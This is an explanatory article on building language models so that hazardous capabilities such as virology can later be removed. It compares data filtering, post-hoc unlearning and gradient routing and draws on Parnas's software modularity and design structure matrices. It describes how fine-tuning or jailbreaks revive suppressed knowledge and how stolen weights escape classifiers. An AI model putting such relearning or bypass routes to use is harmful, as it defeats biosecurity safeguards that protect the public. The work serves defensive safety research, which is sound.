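# Designing AI systems in advance for later capability removal

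## What it means to design for removal

Designing an AI system for capability removal means building a model so that its developer can later remove one hazardous ability, such as advanced virology or offensive cybersecurity, while the rest of the model keeps working. Most work so far concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. These models learn virology the same way they learn grammar, from enormous collections of text. After ordinary training, nobody can identify which part of the model holds the virology, so a developer who may want to remove it has to arrange for that beforehand. Researchers have done this in models of up to about five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They don't yet know whether it works in the much larger models that companies sell.

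Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post about research with the company AE Studio, gives the example of a developer with two kinds of customer. A vetted biosecurity laboratory wants help with virology. Everyone else should get a model that is just as good at writing, programming and ordinary biology but lacks the advanced virology, since the same knowledge that helps a researcher make a vaccine could help somebody design a deadly pathogen. The developer could train a separate model for each, but for the largest models this would be prohibitively expensive.

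Anthropic already sells something close to this split. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model", with strong safeguards around Fable. The public version therefore still contains whatever virology knowledge the restricted version has, and keeping users from reaching it depends on how well the safeguards work.

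### How a capability gets into the weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them. Given some text, it produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. The loss at a single token is about 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred.

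From the loss the training software computes a gradient, which records for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η is the step size. Each step is a gradient update, and a training run consists of many updates.

In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, most of the weights sit in a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part uses several "heads" that work side by side to carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then processes each position on its own through a wide row of hidden units, also called neurons. Heads and hidden units are the pieces a designer can set aside for a single domain.

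Training applies the same update rule whatever the subject of the text. Training on a paper about coronaviruses therefore changes weights that the model also uses for English syntax and school biology, and this overlap is the main reason a capability is hard to remove later.

Pretraining, the longest phase of training, uses general text, often hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Post-training then uses far smaller sets of examples to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning means any further training of a model that already works, and anyone who holds the weights can do it, including attackers. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, say that pretraining supplies capabilities more or less indiscriminately and post-training only draws them out in a usable form.

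### Removal and suppression

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) uses "capability" loosely to mean being able to do one kind of task, and calls a set of capabilities a capability profile. The laboratory in the example needs a profile with virology switched on, and the public needs one with it switched off. Capability removal means changing the model so that it can no longer do the task. Suppression means hiding an ability that the weights still hold, so that a little further training brings it back. The two can look identical from the outside, because the model answers virology questions badly in both cases.

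For single facts, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Had the true answer been 1949, the training text would have been different and so would the trained weights. If a removal procedure has really removed the fact, the weights that come out of it should not differ in any predictable way between the two histories. Write θ for the trained weights, U for the removal procedure and Y for the true answer. The condition is then

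I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Someone who inspects the weights after removal learns nothing about the answer.

The definition only fits facts that nobody could work out from other facts, and most hazardous capabilities are not like that. A good general biologist can work out a fair amount of virology, and a model with good general biology presumably can too. The practical standard for capabilities is therefore whether the model behaves like one that never trained on the hazardous text, even after somebody has tried to bring the ability back. Removal in this sense does not make relearning impossible, because anyone with enough data and computing power can teach virology to a model that never had it.

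The safeguards in common use suppress capabilities. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of hazardous requests being refused. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote a finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model, and that further fine-tuning quickly revives them. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the refusals, draw on the same remaining capabilities without any training.

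A classifier is a separate, smaller model that reads requests or answers and flags dangerous content, leaving the main model's weights unchanged. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that at the June launch, flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company at first blocked almost all biology queries and accepted many false alarms. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and cut the number of biology requests sent to the less capable model by about 85%, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology.

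That episode shows one advantage of classifiers. Anthropic changed what they blocked in several weeks without retraining the main model, which no developer could do with a capability left out of pretraining. But classifiers protect a model only while the developer controls the computers it runs on. An attacker with stolen or published weights can run the model without the classifier. Rathi and Radford point out that even behind a company's own interface, jailbreaks that take little effort have beaten such defences.

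### Unlearning after the fact

A developer who made no provision for removal has two ways to go deeper. One is post-hoc unlearning, which tries to erase a capability from a finished model. It needs two bodies of text: forget data, whose effects should go, and retain data, whose effects should stay. The simplest methods run training backwards on the forget data. Gradient difference, for example, minimises

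L = −L(forget) + α · L(retain)

so that the model gets worse at the first body of text while the second term, with weight α, holds its other abilities in place. Another well-known method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), disturbs the model's internal signals on hazardous prompts and preserves them on harmless ones.

Both methods lower a model's scores on hazardous questions. In 2024, Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning also removes the information from the weights. They used sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and divided each set into five groups of 157 questions. They applied unlearning to all five groups, mainly in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, then fine-tuned the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. If unlearning had removed the facts from the weights, training on four groups could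 not have restored the facts in the fifth. But with every method tested, the model recovered at least 88% of its pre-unlearning accuracy, as long as the unlearning had been mild enough to preserve its other abilities.

Later that year, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) described an even less demanding attack. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text, with no specialised biology content, restored unlearned biology knowledge, usually within 100 steps. By mid-2025, the survey *SoK* (2025) concluded that current unlearning methods "suppress rather than erase".

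Newer results also suggest that knowledge removed after training is fairly easy to restore. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text and measured how much biology text was needed to restore its biology performance to that of an ordinary model. It took 13 million tokens after RMU, compared with 85 to 92 million for models that had never seen the biology articles. Roland and colleagues applied a more recent method, MaxEnt, which pushes the model towards maximum uncertainty on the forget data, to an 800-million-parameter model. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, little more than 1% of the text per hazardous domain in the original training set, mostly reversed the removal.

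In August, *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, against 0.83 for the next best, but its performance still suffered after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget data. A month later, *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), which removed deceptive behaviour rather than knowledge, reported that a few dozen examples were enough for a relearning attack.

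Feng, Xu and colleagues raise a serious objection to some of this evidence in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. They argue that certain tests put substantial new information into the model, so a model that seems to have retained an answer may have just learned it from the test. The objection is strong against any experiment that fine-tunes on the forget data and then asks about the same material. It is much weaker against Deeb and Roger's experiment, which used independent facts for this reason, or against recovery from general web text. Comparison with a model that never had the data also helps distinguish recovery from new learning. Siddiqui et al. (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that a wide variety of unlearning methods were vulnerable to relearning, whereas the accuracy of a model retrained from scratch without the forget data stayed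 at 50%.

Siddiqui et al. also found that resistance to relearning depends on measurable properties of the weights, such as the distance between the original and unlearned models, and used this finding to build more resistant methods. So post-hoc unlearning might still work, but a developer who relies on it today should expect a brief round of fine-tuning to undo it.

### Leaving the text out

The other way is data filtering, in which developers find the forget data before pretraining and leave it out. The model then never acquires the capability, apart from what it can infer from the rest of the data, so an attacker has little to uncover.

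Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data at Anthropic. They scored every document with a classifier and discarded those above a threshold. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% with filtering. Blind guessing scores 25%, so the margin above chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which the team reports as a 33% relative reduction. Performance on prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

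The result is encouraging but limited. The unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance, so there was little capability to remove, and the team left resistance to fine-tuning for future work. The classifier results also give reason for caution, because the version that did best on the team's synthetic test documents, a large model with written instructions, made the filter slightly worse when the team added it as a second check on real pretraining text.

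O'Brien and colleagues supply much stronger evidence. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering for knowledge related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. Accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, about the level of chance, on a version of the WMDP biology questions without answer options. On a multiple-choice version it fell only from 43% to 35%, perhaps because models can exploit clues in the answer options. Average scores on general tests changed by about half a percentage point.

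The team then attacked its own models. Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers on the forbidden topics did not bring the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered one, and the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly weakened those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models' one clear weakness was that they could competently use a passage containing the answer when it was included in the prompt. Filtering removes stored knowledge but not the ability to read, so a model with a search tool may get much of the missing material back.

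The filter also removed useful text. On a test set that included web documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It flagged harmless documents because it includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies". The blocklist removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the final phase of training, the team also used a second-stage classifier to recheck flagged documents, which roughly halved the text lost.

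Rathi and Radford reduced this waste by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous capability and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve, and they trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much of an ordinary model's training compute would be enough to reach the same loss on medical text as a filtered model. For their largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth with token filtering and about one thirtieth with document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable decline on other subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as model size increased, which is a hopeful sign for larger models, although 1.8 billion parameters is still small.

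### What a designed-in method has to deliver

Filtering training data removes a capability far more thoroughly than unlearning does, but each training run produces only one capability profile. A developer whose two customers need different profiles must train twice. Four hazardous domains, each either kept or filtered out, give 16 possible profiles, and producing all of them would take 16 runs. The developer must also choose the profile before training. If a laboratory asks for help with nuclear physics a year later and the developer has filtered that out, only more training can restore it.

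A model designed for removal would instead learn everything in one training run, with its knowledge of each hazardous domain confined to a removable module, a set of weights that the developer can delete or switch off. One way to build such a model is gradient routing, in which the developer chooses which weights each training example can update. Any such design must meet four requirements.

The removal has to be deep enough that a model without its virology module is about as hard to retrain in virology as a model that never saw the virology text. This makes data filtering the natural standard of comparison.

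Removing a hazardous capability must leave the model's general ability intact, and tests for damage should focus on subjects closely related to the hazard. Removing virology can easily leave a model's knowledge of French intact, but it may damage its knowledge of immunology and vaccine research, because hazardous and useful knowledge overlap in those fields. This problem is known as entanglement. Roland and colleagues concede that where the overlap is large, clean separation may be impossible by any method.

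The method also has to tolerate labelling errors. With several hundred million documents, developers have to rely on a lightweight classifier or a list of keywords to identify which ones count as virology. When Shilov and colleagues tried to filter Spanish out of a small bilingual model, the effect of filtering weakened quickly once even a few Spanish texts slipped through. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about poor labels, but their remedy is to filter more aggressively, which removes more harmless text. A better design would still steer most of the missed documents' influence into the removable module.

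Finally, one training run must serve all the profiles without much extra computation, and the model must not be so hard to build and operate that a developer would rather keep the classifiers.

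## Deciding what each removable part should hold

A developer must decide before training what each removable part will contain. Software engineers faced a similar problem half a century ago, when programs became too large for one programmer and teams had to divide them into modules. Most teams divided them according to the order of the processing steps. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) argued that this is almost always the wrong way to start. His argument applies fairly well to language models, up to a point.

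### Two ways to divide one program

Parnas's example is a small program that makes an index of titles. It reads lines of text, produces every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. The title "history of bread" also appears as "of bread history" and "bread history of", so a reader can find it under any of its words.

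The conventional design starts from a flowchart and makes each step a module. One module reads the lines into memory, others make the shifts, sort them and print them, and a master control module runs the rest in order. The modules work directly on tables that earlier ones left in memory, so every programmer has to know the layout of those tables.

Parnas's alternative adds a module for storing lines, and no other module accesses the stored text directly. Code that needs a character calls a function, CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r. Only the line storage module contains the code that locates that character in memory. The circular shifter offers a matching function for the shifted lines. It may keep a table of shifts or compute each one on demand, and the code that calls it works either way.

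Both designs produce a working index. They differ in how much a programmer must rewrite after a change of mind, and Parnas lists five decisions that somebody may well want to revise:

| Decision that changes | Modules to rewrite in the flowchart design | Modules to rewrite in Parnas's design |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory at once | Every module | Line storage |
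| Packing four characters into each machine word | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of the shifted lines | Circular shift, alphabetiser, output | Circular shifter |
| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Alphabetiser, output | Alphabetiser |

His rule, which he calls information hiding, is to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then design each module to hide one of them from the other modules. He admits to breaking this rule. He specified that his circular shifter would deliver the shifts in a fixed order, which the other modules didn't need, and this ruled out a version that produced them already sorted.

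The developer of a language model is most likely to change its decisions about which capabilities each deployment should have. While no developer expects to withdraw grammar, one may want to withdraw virology from most customers now and from others later.

### The uses relation

Hiding a decision inside a part makes the part easy to change, but it isn't enough to make the part easy to remove. Parnas (1979) returned to the subject after hearing the same complaints from many programmers, including some who had tried to release a reduced version of a system and found that it "would not work until everything worked". He writes that anyone can delete code and still have something that runs, but the result is not the program that people would have designed if they had wanted the smaller one from the start. The same is true of setting some of a network's weights to zero.

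He traces the trouble to four flaws. First, too much of the program may be written assuming that a feature is present. One operating system supported exactly three conversational languages and had error tables with room for three entries, so a programmer who dropped a language could not recover the space without rewriting large sections. Second, a program may be a chain of components that each need the output format of the one before, so deleting one leaves the next without the input it needs. Third, a single component may do two jobs, such as synchronising processes and passing messages between them, so a programmer cannot remove one job and keep the other. Fourth, components may depend on each other in a loop. If an operating system's scheduler stores its data through the file system, no tasks can run until the file system works.

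An ordinary transformer has something like the first three of these flaws. Its knowledge of virology is spread through the network, its layers form a chain, and the same hidden units serve many subjects.

Parnas's remedy is based on what he calls the uses relation. Program A uses program B if A may need a correct version of B to meet its own specification. This is different from calling B. If A's specification requires only that it call B, A meets that specification even when B is broken, so A calls B without using it. Most programs also use the interrupt handler, which processes signals from the hardware, although they never call it.

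He would let A use B only when four conditions hold:

- A is essentially simpler because it uses B.
- B is not substantially more complex because it may not use A.
- There is a useful version of the system that contains B but not A.
- There is no conceivably useful version that contains A but not B.

If the relation has no loops, the programs fall into levels. Those at level 0 use nothing, and those at each higher level use only programs below them. A designer can then cut off the upper levels and still have a working system. Write S for the set of parts left in one deployment. The condition for S to work is

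if A ∈ S and A uses B, then B ∈ S

It follows that a part is removable only if nothing that must survive uses it.

Let A be advanced virology and B general biology. Virology is certainly simpler to learn with a grounding in biology. The public model, which has biology but not advanced virology, is useful, and nobody wants a model that has virology without general biology. The condition about B's complexity is doubtful because virology is entangled with fields such as immunology.

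Parnas often found pairs of programs that would each benefit from using the other. His solution, which he calls sandwiching, is to split one of them into two slices. For virology, the lower slice might explain how viruses enter cells and why vaccines work, and immunology would use that slice. The upper slice would cover subjects such as altering how easily a virus spreads. It would use immunology, and it would be the only removable slice.

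### Choosing the categories

For a model, the developer starts by listing every capability it might later withdraw from anyone. In *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, Parnas, Clements and Weiss applied information hiding to the flight software of the A-7E aircraft. They point out that the method requires designers to estimate how likely each change is. One designer may lack the experience to do this, so the three set up formal reviews to draw on people who had it. For a model, the reviewers would be specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity, and someone who knows what customers need.

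The lists proposed so far differ. Roland and colleagues chose virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A category therefore doesn't have to be hazardous, as long as some deployment should lack it. The online post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* lists 16 categories, including manipulation techniques, the methods used to evaluate the model, details about the company's staff, and the knowledge that the model is an AI. The post describes the categories as independent, which would allow 65,536 combinations, but at least some seem to depend on others. A model can hardly know its own capabilities and limitations as an AI without knowing that it is one, and that dependency alone rules out a quarter of the combinations.

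Parnas and colleagues put details that are likely to change independently into separate modules. By the same reasoning, a developer can put capabilities it would always withdraw together into one module, but should separate capabilities that different customers need. For example, a single module for all weapons-related science would give the vetted biosecurity laboratory nuclear physics capabilities it doesn't need.

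Parnas would go further and look for the smallest possible increments, often smaller than a user would think to ask for. He warns that when people say two functions are almost always used together, "almost" really means "not". With models, there is a reason to keep categories broader, because a narrower category has less text to learn from and leaves more documents that could also belong to a neighbouring category. It probably makes sense to split a category only where a plausible customer would need the split.

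The last step is to decide which parts may depend on which. A hazardous module may rely on the core, the always-active weights that hold grammar, arithmetic and ordinary biology, but the core must never rely on a hazardous module. The training procedure has to enforce this, for instance by switching modules off during some of the training on general text. If the developer wants every combination of modules to work, the modules should not rely on each other either. For example, if the cybersecurity module relied on the module for private code, a customer with only the cybersecurity module would get a damaged version.

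### Labels draw the boundary

The developer of a neural network controls what a module learns mainly by choosing which text trains it, whereas a programmer writes a software module's contents directly. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes this as supervised localisation, because the user chooses where to route the data. The developer therefore sets the module's boundary by labelling the training text.

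Labelling whole datasets takes the least work. Roland and colleagues did this, but their cybersecurity data included research papers on networking and operating systems as well as security and cryptography, so deleting that module would also remove some ordinary computer science. Labelling by source also risks teaching a module the format of academic papers instead of their subject. To guard against this, the team added 160 million tokens of general research papers, processed in the same way, to the core's training data.

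Shilov and colleagues gave each Wikipedia article a single label, the highest-scoring of the 64 topics in Wikipedia's own topic classifier. An article on antiviral drugs that scored slightly higher for medicine than for biology would count as medicine, even if it contained a lot of biology.

Rathi and Radford classified text token by token. Whether the word "virus" concerns virology or computer security depends on the words around it, so their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token. They also wanted every word in a medical phrase such as "insert the catheter" to count as medical. To get their first labels, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal signals into features that people can describe. They marked a token as medical if at least two medical features were unusually strong there, then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens with any positive medical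 signal. A classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse, which should help in fields where token labels are hard to obtain.

Labelling even a few tokens can have some effect. In an experiment in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, researchers routed only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "COVID" and "RNA", to reserved hidden units. Deleting those units raised the loss by 0.182 on virology text and by 0.032 on general text. This means the probability the model typically gave to the correct token fell by about 17% on virology text and 3% on general text. The loss also rose on virology tokens outside those 20, but the overall effect was modest and far from removing the capability.

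All these schemes label subjects, which are not quite the same as capabilities. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies medical knowledge, though ideally they would remove any text that improves medical ability. A chapter on protein chemistry might improve a model's virology skills more than a news report about a flu outbreak, even though only the news report mentions a virus.

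A labeller doesn't have to settle every case. Shilov and colleagues divide training text into three classes. Text that clearly belongs to the hazardous domain updates only the removable module, text that clearly falls outside it trains the core with the module switched off, and uncertain text updates both. In their Wikipedia experiment they put 90% of the non-biology text in the uncertain class, so the clearly safe class can be fairly small. The scheme relies on absorption, the tendency of unlabelled hazardous text to update a module that has already specialised in that domain. Roland and colleagues used a similar rule when they left half their data unlabelled, and this removed the hazardous capabilities far better than filtering with the same labels.

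Tests like these mostly drop labels at random. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic blind spots, which a real classifier is likely to have. A classifier might miss nearly every virology paper in Portuguese, for example. The module would then have few labelled examples of that kind to specialise on, and absorption might be weaker for the unlabelled papers the developer needed it to cover.

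### A vaccine review with a hazardous passage

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* suggests attaching the labels directly to documents. Developers could search for a standard set of unique markers, called "canary strings", with one for each category. The paper also suggests plain-language notes on what is dangerous in a document and why, and structured cards that software can read. Its sample card, for a virology review, marks lines 450 to 520 as a protocol for changing how easily a virus spreads, and lists the danger, the category, who checked it and how confident they were.

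Suppose the review has 1,500 lines, and all of it is about vaccines except the hazardous passage, which makes up less than 5% of the text. If the developer labels the whole document as virology, more than 1,400 lines of vaccine science go into the removable module, and the public model loses what it would have learned from them. If the developer labels it "safe", the core learns the protocol, and deleting the module won't remove it. If the label is "uncertain", where the knowledge ends up depends on absorption.

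Labelling by passage is clearly better here, but later paragraphs may discuss the protocol's results, and the core will then learn to predict those paragraphs with the protocol in its context. Rathi and Radford compared two ways of handling this when filtering tokens. One leaves the hazardous tokens visible but doesn't train the model to predict them, which keeps the text coherent but may let the model learn something about them from context. The other replaces them with a placeholder. In their largest model, relearning took roughly four times as much text when the tokens were replaced as when they were left visible.

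In the text around the protocol, one paragraph might explain which viral protein the vaccine targets and why mutations in it matter. Vaccine designers use that knowledge, so it has to go into the core, even though it would also help someone trying to follow the protocol. A sentence summarising why an earlier team modified the virus could reasonably go in the uncertain class.

*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes labelling data with one or more capabilities, each matched to a module. This suits documents that cover two fields, but it could make modules depend on each other. If a passage trains two modules together, each may learn only part of the material, and a customer with only one of them would be missing the rest.

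The structured cards are only a suggestion, and the post reports no test of them. A card that gives the exact location of a dangerous passage and explains the danger would also be very useful to an attacker. Developers would therefore have to keep the cards private, which would hinder the post's goal of sharing one standard across organisations.

### Where the comparison with software fails

CHAR(r,w,c) has a written definition, so a programmer who follows it can rewrite the line storage module without consulting anyone. Modules in a neural network have no such definition. In the 800-million-parameter model that Roland and colleagues built, the modules in each of the 24 layers read a list of 1,600 numbers and add their output to the core's. Training determines the meaning of those numbers jointly for the core and the modules, and further training can change it.

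Software also exists as source code, where the modules are separate and programmers make their changes, and as an assembled program, which only has to run. Parnas notes that his two index programs could therefore be identical once assembled. A network has no source code in this sense, so any separation has to exist in the weights that do the computing.

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers can reason about one software module at a time because it has a contract with the rest of the program, and that neural networks largely lack such contracts. The paper proposes a substitute for these contracts in classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into classes. The separated components must together agree with the original network on close calls, where a small change to the input would change the answer, and they must differ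 enough from one another. Comparing average accuracy is not enough, because two networks can have similar scores and still disagree on the close calls.

Transformers that classify text largely passed this test, while image classifiers often failed. The result for text is encouraging, but classifying text is much simpler than writing it, and Lee and colleagues were not trying to remove dangerous knowledge. The earlier *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) focused on reusing and replacing modules. It left the hiding of changes, the benefit Parnas cared about most, for future work.

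The uses relation is also hard to apply to a network, because Parnas defines it by what each program's specification requires, and no part of a network has a specification. A developer has to discover the dependencies by measurement, for example by switching a part off and recording what else gets worse. Parnas's rules help a developer choose the modules, but they can't guarantee that the trained network will be divided that way.

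### When there is no clean boundary

Entanglement is the hardest problem for any choice of categories. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that harmless and hazardous work in the same field share vocabulary and sentence structure, so a model represents them similarly in its early layers and separates them mainly in deeper ones. Often they differ only in purpose, such as whether someone wants to patch a software flaw or exploit it. The paper calls entanglement an "intrinsic geometric property" of transformer representations.

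That may be true of some overlap, but training also affects how much there is. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia text. They used Shilov and colleagues' form of gradient routing, with biology as the removable domain, for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training. More routing made the models' internal representations of biology more distinct from those of other subjects, with the largest increase between 40 and 60%.

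They then applied three standard unlearning methods to each model, leaving the reserved weights in place. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models suffered about a quarter as much damage to unrelated knowledge under two of the methods. Under the third, the advantage was only about 1.3-fold, and the error ranges overlapped. The data and unlearning methods were the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models themselves, though Wybitul and colleagues concede that routing may have changed other things about the models besides entanglement. Biology separated only about two-thirds as far from medicine, chemistry and environmental science as from unrelated subjects, and those neighbouring fields also took more damage from unlearning.

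A developer could try to predict such damage before settling on the categories. *PreUnlearn* (2026) does this for post-hoc unlearning, using features of the forget data and of the knowledge at risk, and treats damage within the same field separately from damage elsewhere. Such a forecast would help a developer decide whether to widen or narrow a module whose boundary is uncertain. A wider module would include neighbouring subjects such as immunology, which is safer but means the public loses more when the module is removed. A narrower one leaves the shared knowledge in the core permanently.

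Parnas and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in the aircraft software. They wanted to confine all information about replaceable hardware to a few modules, but the displays for pilots and maintenance crews needed some of it. They marked the modules that supplied it as "restricted" and limited which other programs could use them. When the boundary between two modules was unclear, they used a precise requirements document to settle it. A model developer could likewise write a rule for borderline text, so that labellers treat similar passages alike, and keep classifiers in place to monitor the entangled knowledge that stays in the core.

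Narrow modules may not work for offensive cybersecurity. Finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or attack it, so defensive work uses nearly everything an attacker needs. A public model that keeps its defensive skills will therefore keep most of the offensive ones. The alternative is to make the whole field removable, as Roland and colleagues did, and to switch it back on for defenders the developer has vetted.

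## Mapping which parts depend on which

Once a developer has chosen what each module should hold, it needs to know what else would stop working if a module were removed. Engineers record these dependencies in a design structure matrix (DSM), a square table that lists every element of a design both down the side and across the top. A mark in a cell means that the element in that row depends on the element in that column. *Design Evolution of an Open Source Project Using an Improved Modularity Metric* credits Steward with pioneering the technique and Eppinger with extending it.

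### Direct and indirect dependence

In a hypothetical example, a model has five areas of ability. General biology uses language, virology uses language and biology, laboratory troubleshooting uses language and virology, and cybersecurity uses only language.

| | Language | Biology | Virology | Troubleshooting | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | itself | | | | |
| Biology | direct | itself | | | |
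| Virology | direct | direct | itself | | |
| Troubleshooting | direct | indirect | direct | itself | |
| Cybersecurity | direct | | | | itself |

Troubleshooting doesn't use biology directly, but it uses virology, which does. A fault in biology could therefore reach troubleshooting in two steps. Nobody can trace such chains by eye through thousands of elements, so analysts use matrix multiplication. Let D be the matrix of direct dependencies, with a 1 for each direct mark and a 0 everywhere else. D² then counts the chains of two links, D³ the chains of three, and so on. Adding them up gives the visibility matrix:

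V = D⁰ + D + D² + … + Dᴺ

Here N is the number of elements, D⁰ links each element to itself, and any total above zero counts as 1. The propagation cost is the share of cells in V that are filled:

propagation cost = (sum of all entries in V) / N²

*Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) explains propagation cost as the fraction of a system that a change to a randomly chosen element could affect.

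In the invented model, 12 of the 25 cells are filled, so the propagation cost is 48%. If the developer teaches troubleshooting with examples about yeast instead of viruses, troubleshooting will use biology in place of virology, leaving 11 cells filled. The propagation cost falls only to 44%, but virology's column now contains only its own entry, so the developer can delete virology without harming anything else.

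If the virology module instead learned for itself whatever biology it needed, but troubleshooting still used virology, only 10 cells would be filled. The propagation cost would be 40%, the lowest of the three, but deleting virology would still break troubleshooting.

A part can be removed only if its column is empty except for its own cell. A low average in the column is not enough. The table shows Parnas's uses relation. If the developer will always remove several parts together, their columns only have to be empty in the rows of the parts that stay. Checking the direct marks is enough, because any chain of dependencies that ends at virology must include a part that depends on virology directly.

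If biology also came to use virology, the two would form a loop of the kind Parnas warned about, and the developer could not delete one without the other. Baldwin and colleagues call a set of elements that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly, a "cyclic group", and call the largest such group in a system its "Core".

### Coupling in real software

Redesigning a program can change these patterns substantially. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) used DSMs to compare the Linux operating system, an open-source project, with the Mozilla web browser, which began as a proprietary product. Linux was considerably more modular than the first version of Mozilla. Mozilla's developers then redesigned the browser to make it more modular, and the new version was more modular than Linux.

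*Hidden Structure* reports that the Core held 33% of Mozilla's files in April 1998, 29% just before the redesign, and 15% by December. The benefit lasted as Mozilla later grew from 1,508 files to 3,405, with the Core growing only from 223 files to 269.

The same figures show that the redesign left far fewer files in the Core, but each one that remained was about as hard to remove as before. The Core and the files that depended on it made up about 60% of the program in April and about 61% in December.

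Baldwin and colleagues later mapped 1,286 releases of 17 applications. They classed two-thirds of the releases as having one dominant Core, but they could not predict whether a release had one from its direct dependencies or from how programmers had sorted the files into directories. In one version of Linux, the 118 Core files were spread across eight of the ten top-level directories. Model developers should likewise expect hidden dependencies between modules that look separate in the design.

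A program's purpose also doesn't dictate how interdependent its parts have to be. When the team compared five pairs of open-source and commercial programs of similar size and function, the commercial program had the larger Core in every pair. In the financial software pair, the Core contained 3.4% of the open-source program's files and 69.6% of the commercial program's.

*The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2007), an earlier study by the same three researchers, examines what happens to tightly coupled files (those with many dependencies) over a product's life. The researchers followed one commercial program through six major releases over 15 years, as it grew from 156 to 2,756 source files. They recorded which files called functions in which others, then checked which files remained in the next release.

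Tightly coupled files were, in their words, "harder to kill". Between the second and third releases, the developers dropped 23 of the 24 files with few direct or indirect dependencies in either direction, but only 41 of the 189 files with many in both. Having many incoming dependencies (a full column in the DSM) protected a file from removal much more than having many outgoing ones (a full row). Across all the releases, a file that many others depended on was about as likely to survive whether or not it depended on many others itself.

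Coupled files also kept gaining dependencies. MacCormack and colleagues counted how often a surviving file gained a new dependency on another surviving file, which they treat as a surprise because added or removed files don't explain it. For the last release, their statistical model gives a 52% chance of this for a file with many dependencies in both directions and under 2% for a file with few.

The coupled files may instead have survived because they did the most important work. MacCormack and colleagues reply that developers should want to replace important files more often, as better techniques arrive. This is only partly convincing, because a programmer can improve a file without replacing it. The study also recorded which files disappeared, not which ones developers had tried to remove, and it covers a single product, although the team reports similar results from other software. The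 study is fair evidence that incoming dependencies make removal harder, but weaker evidence of how much harder.

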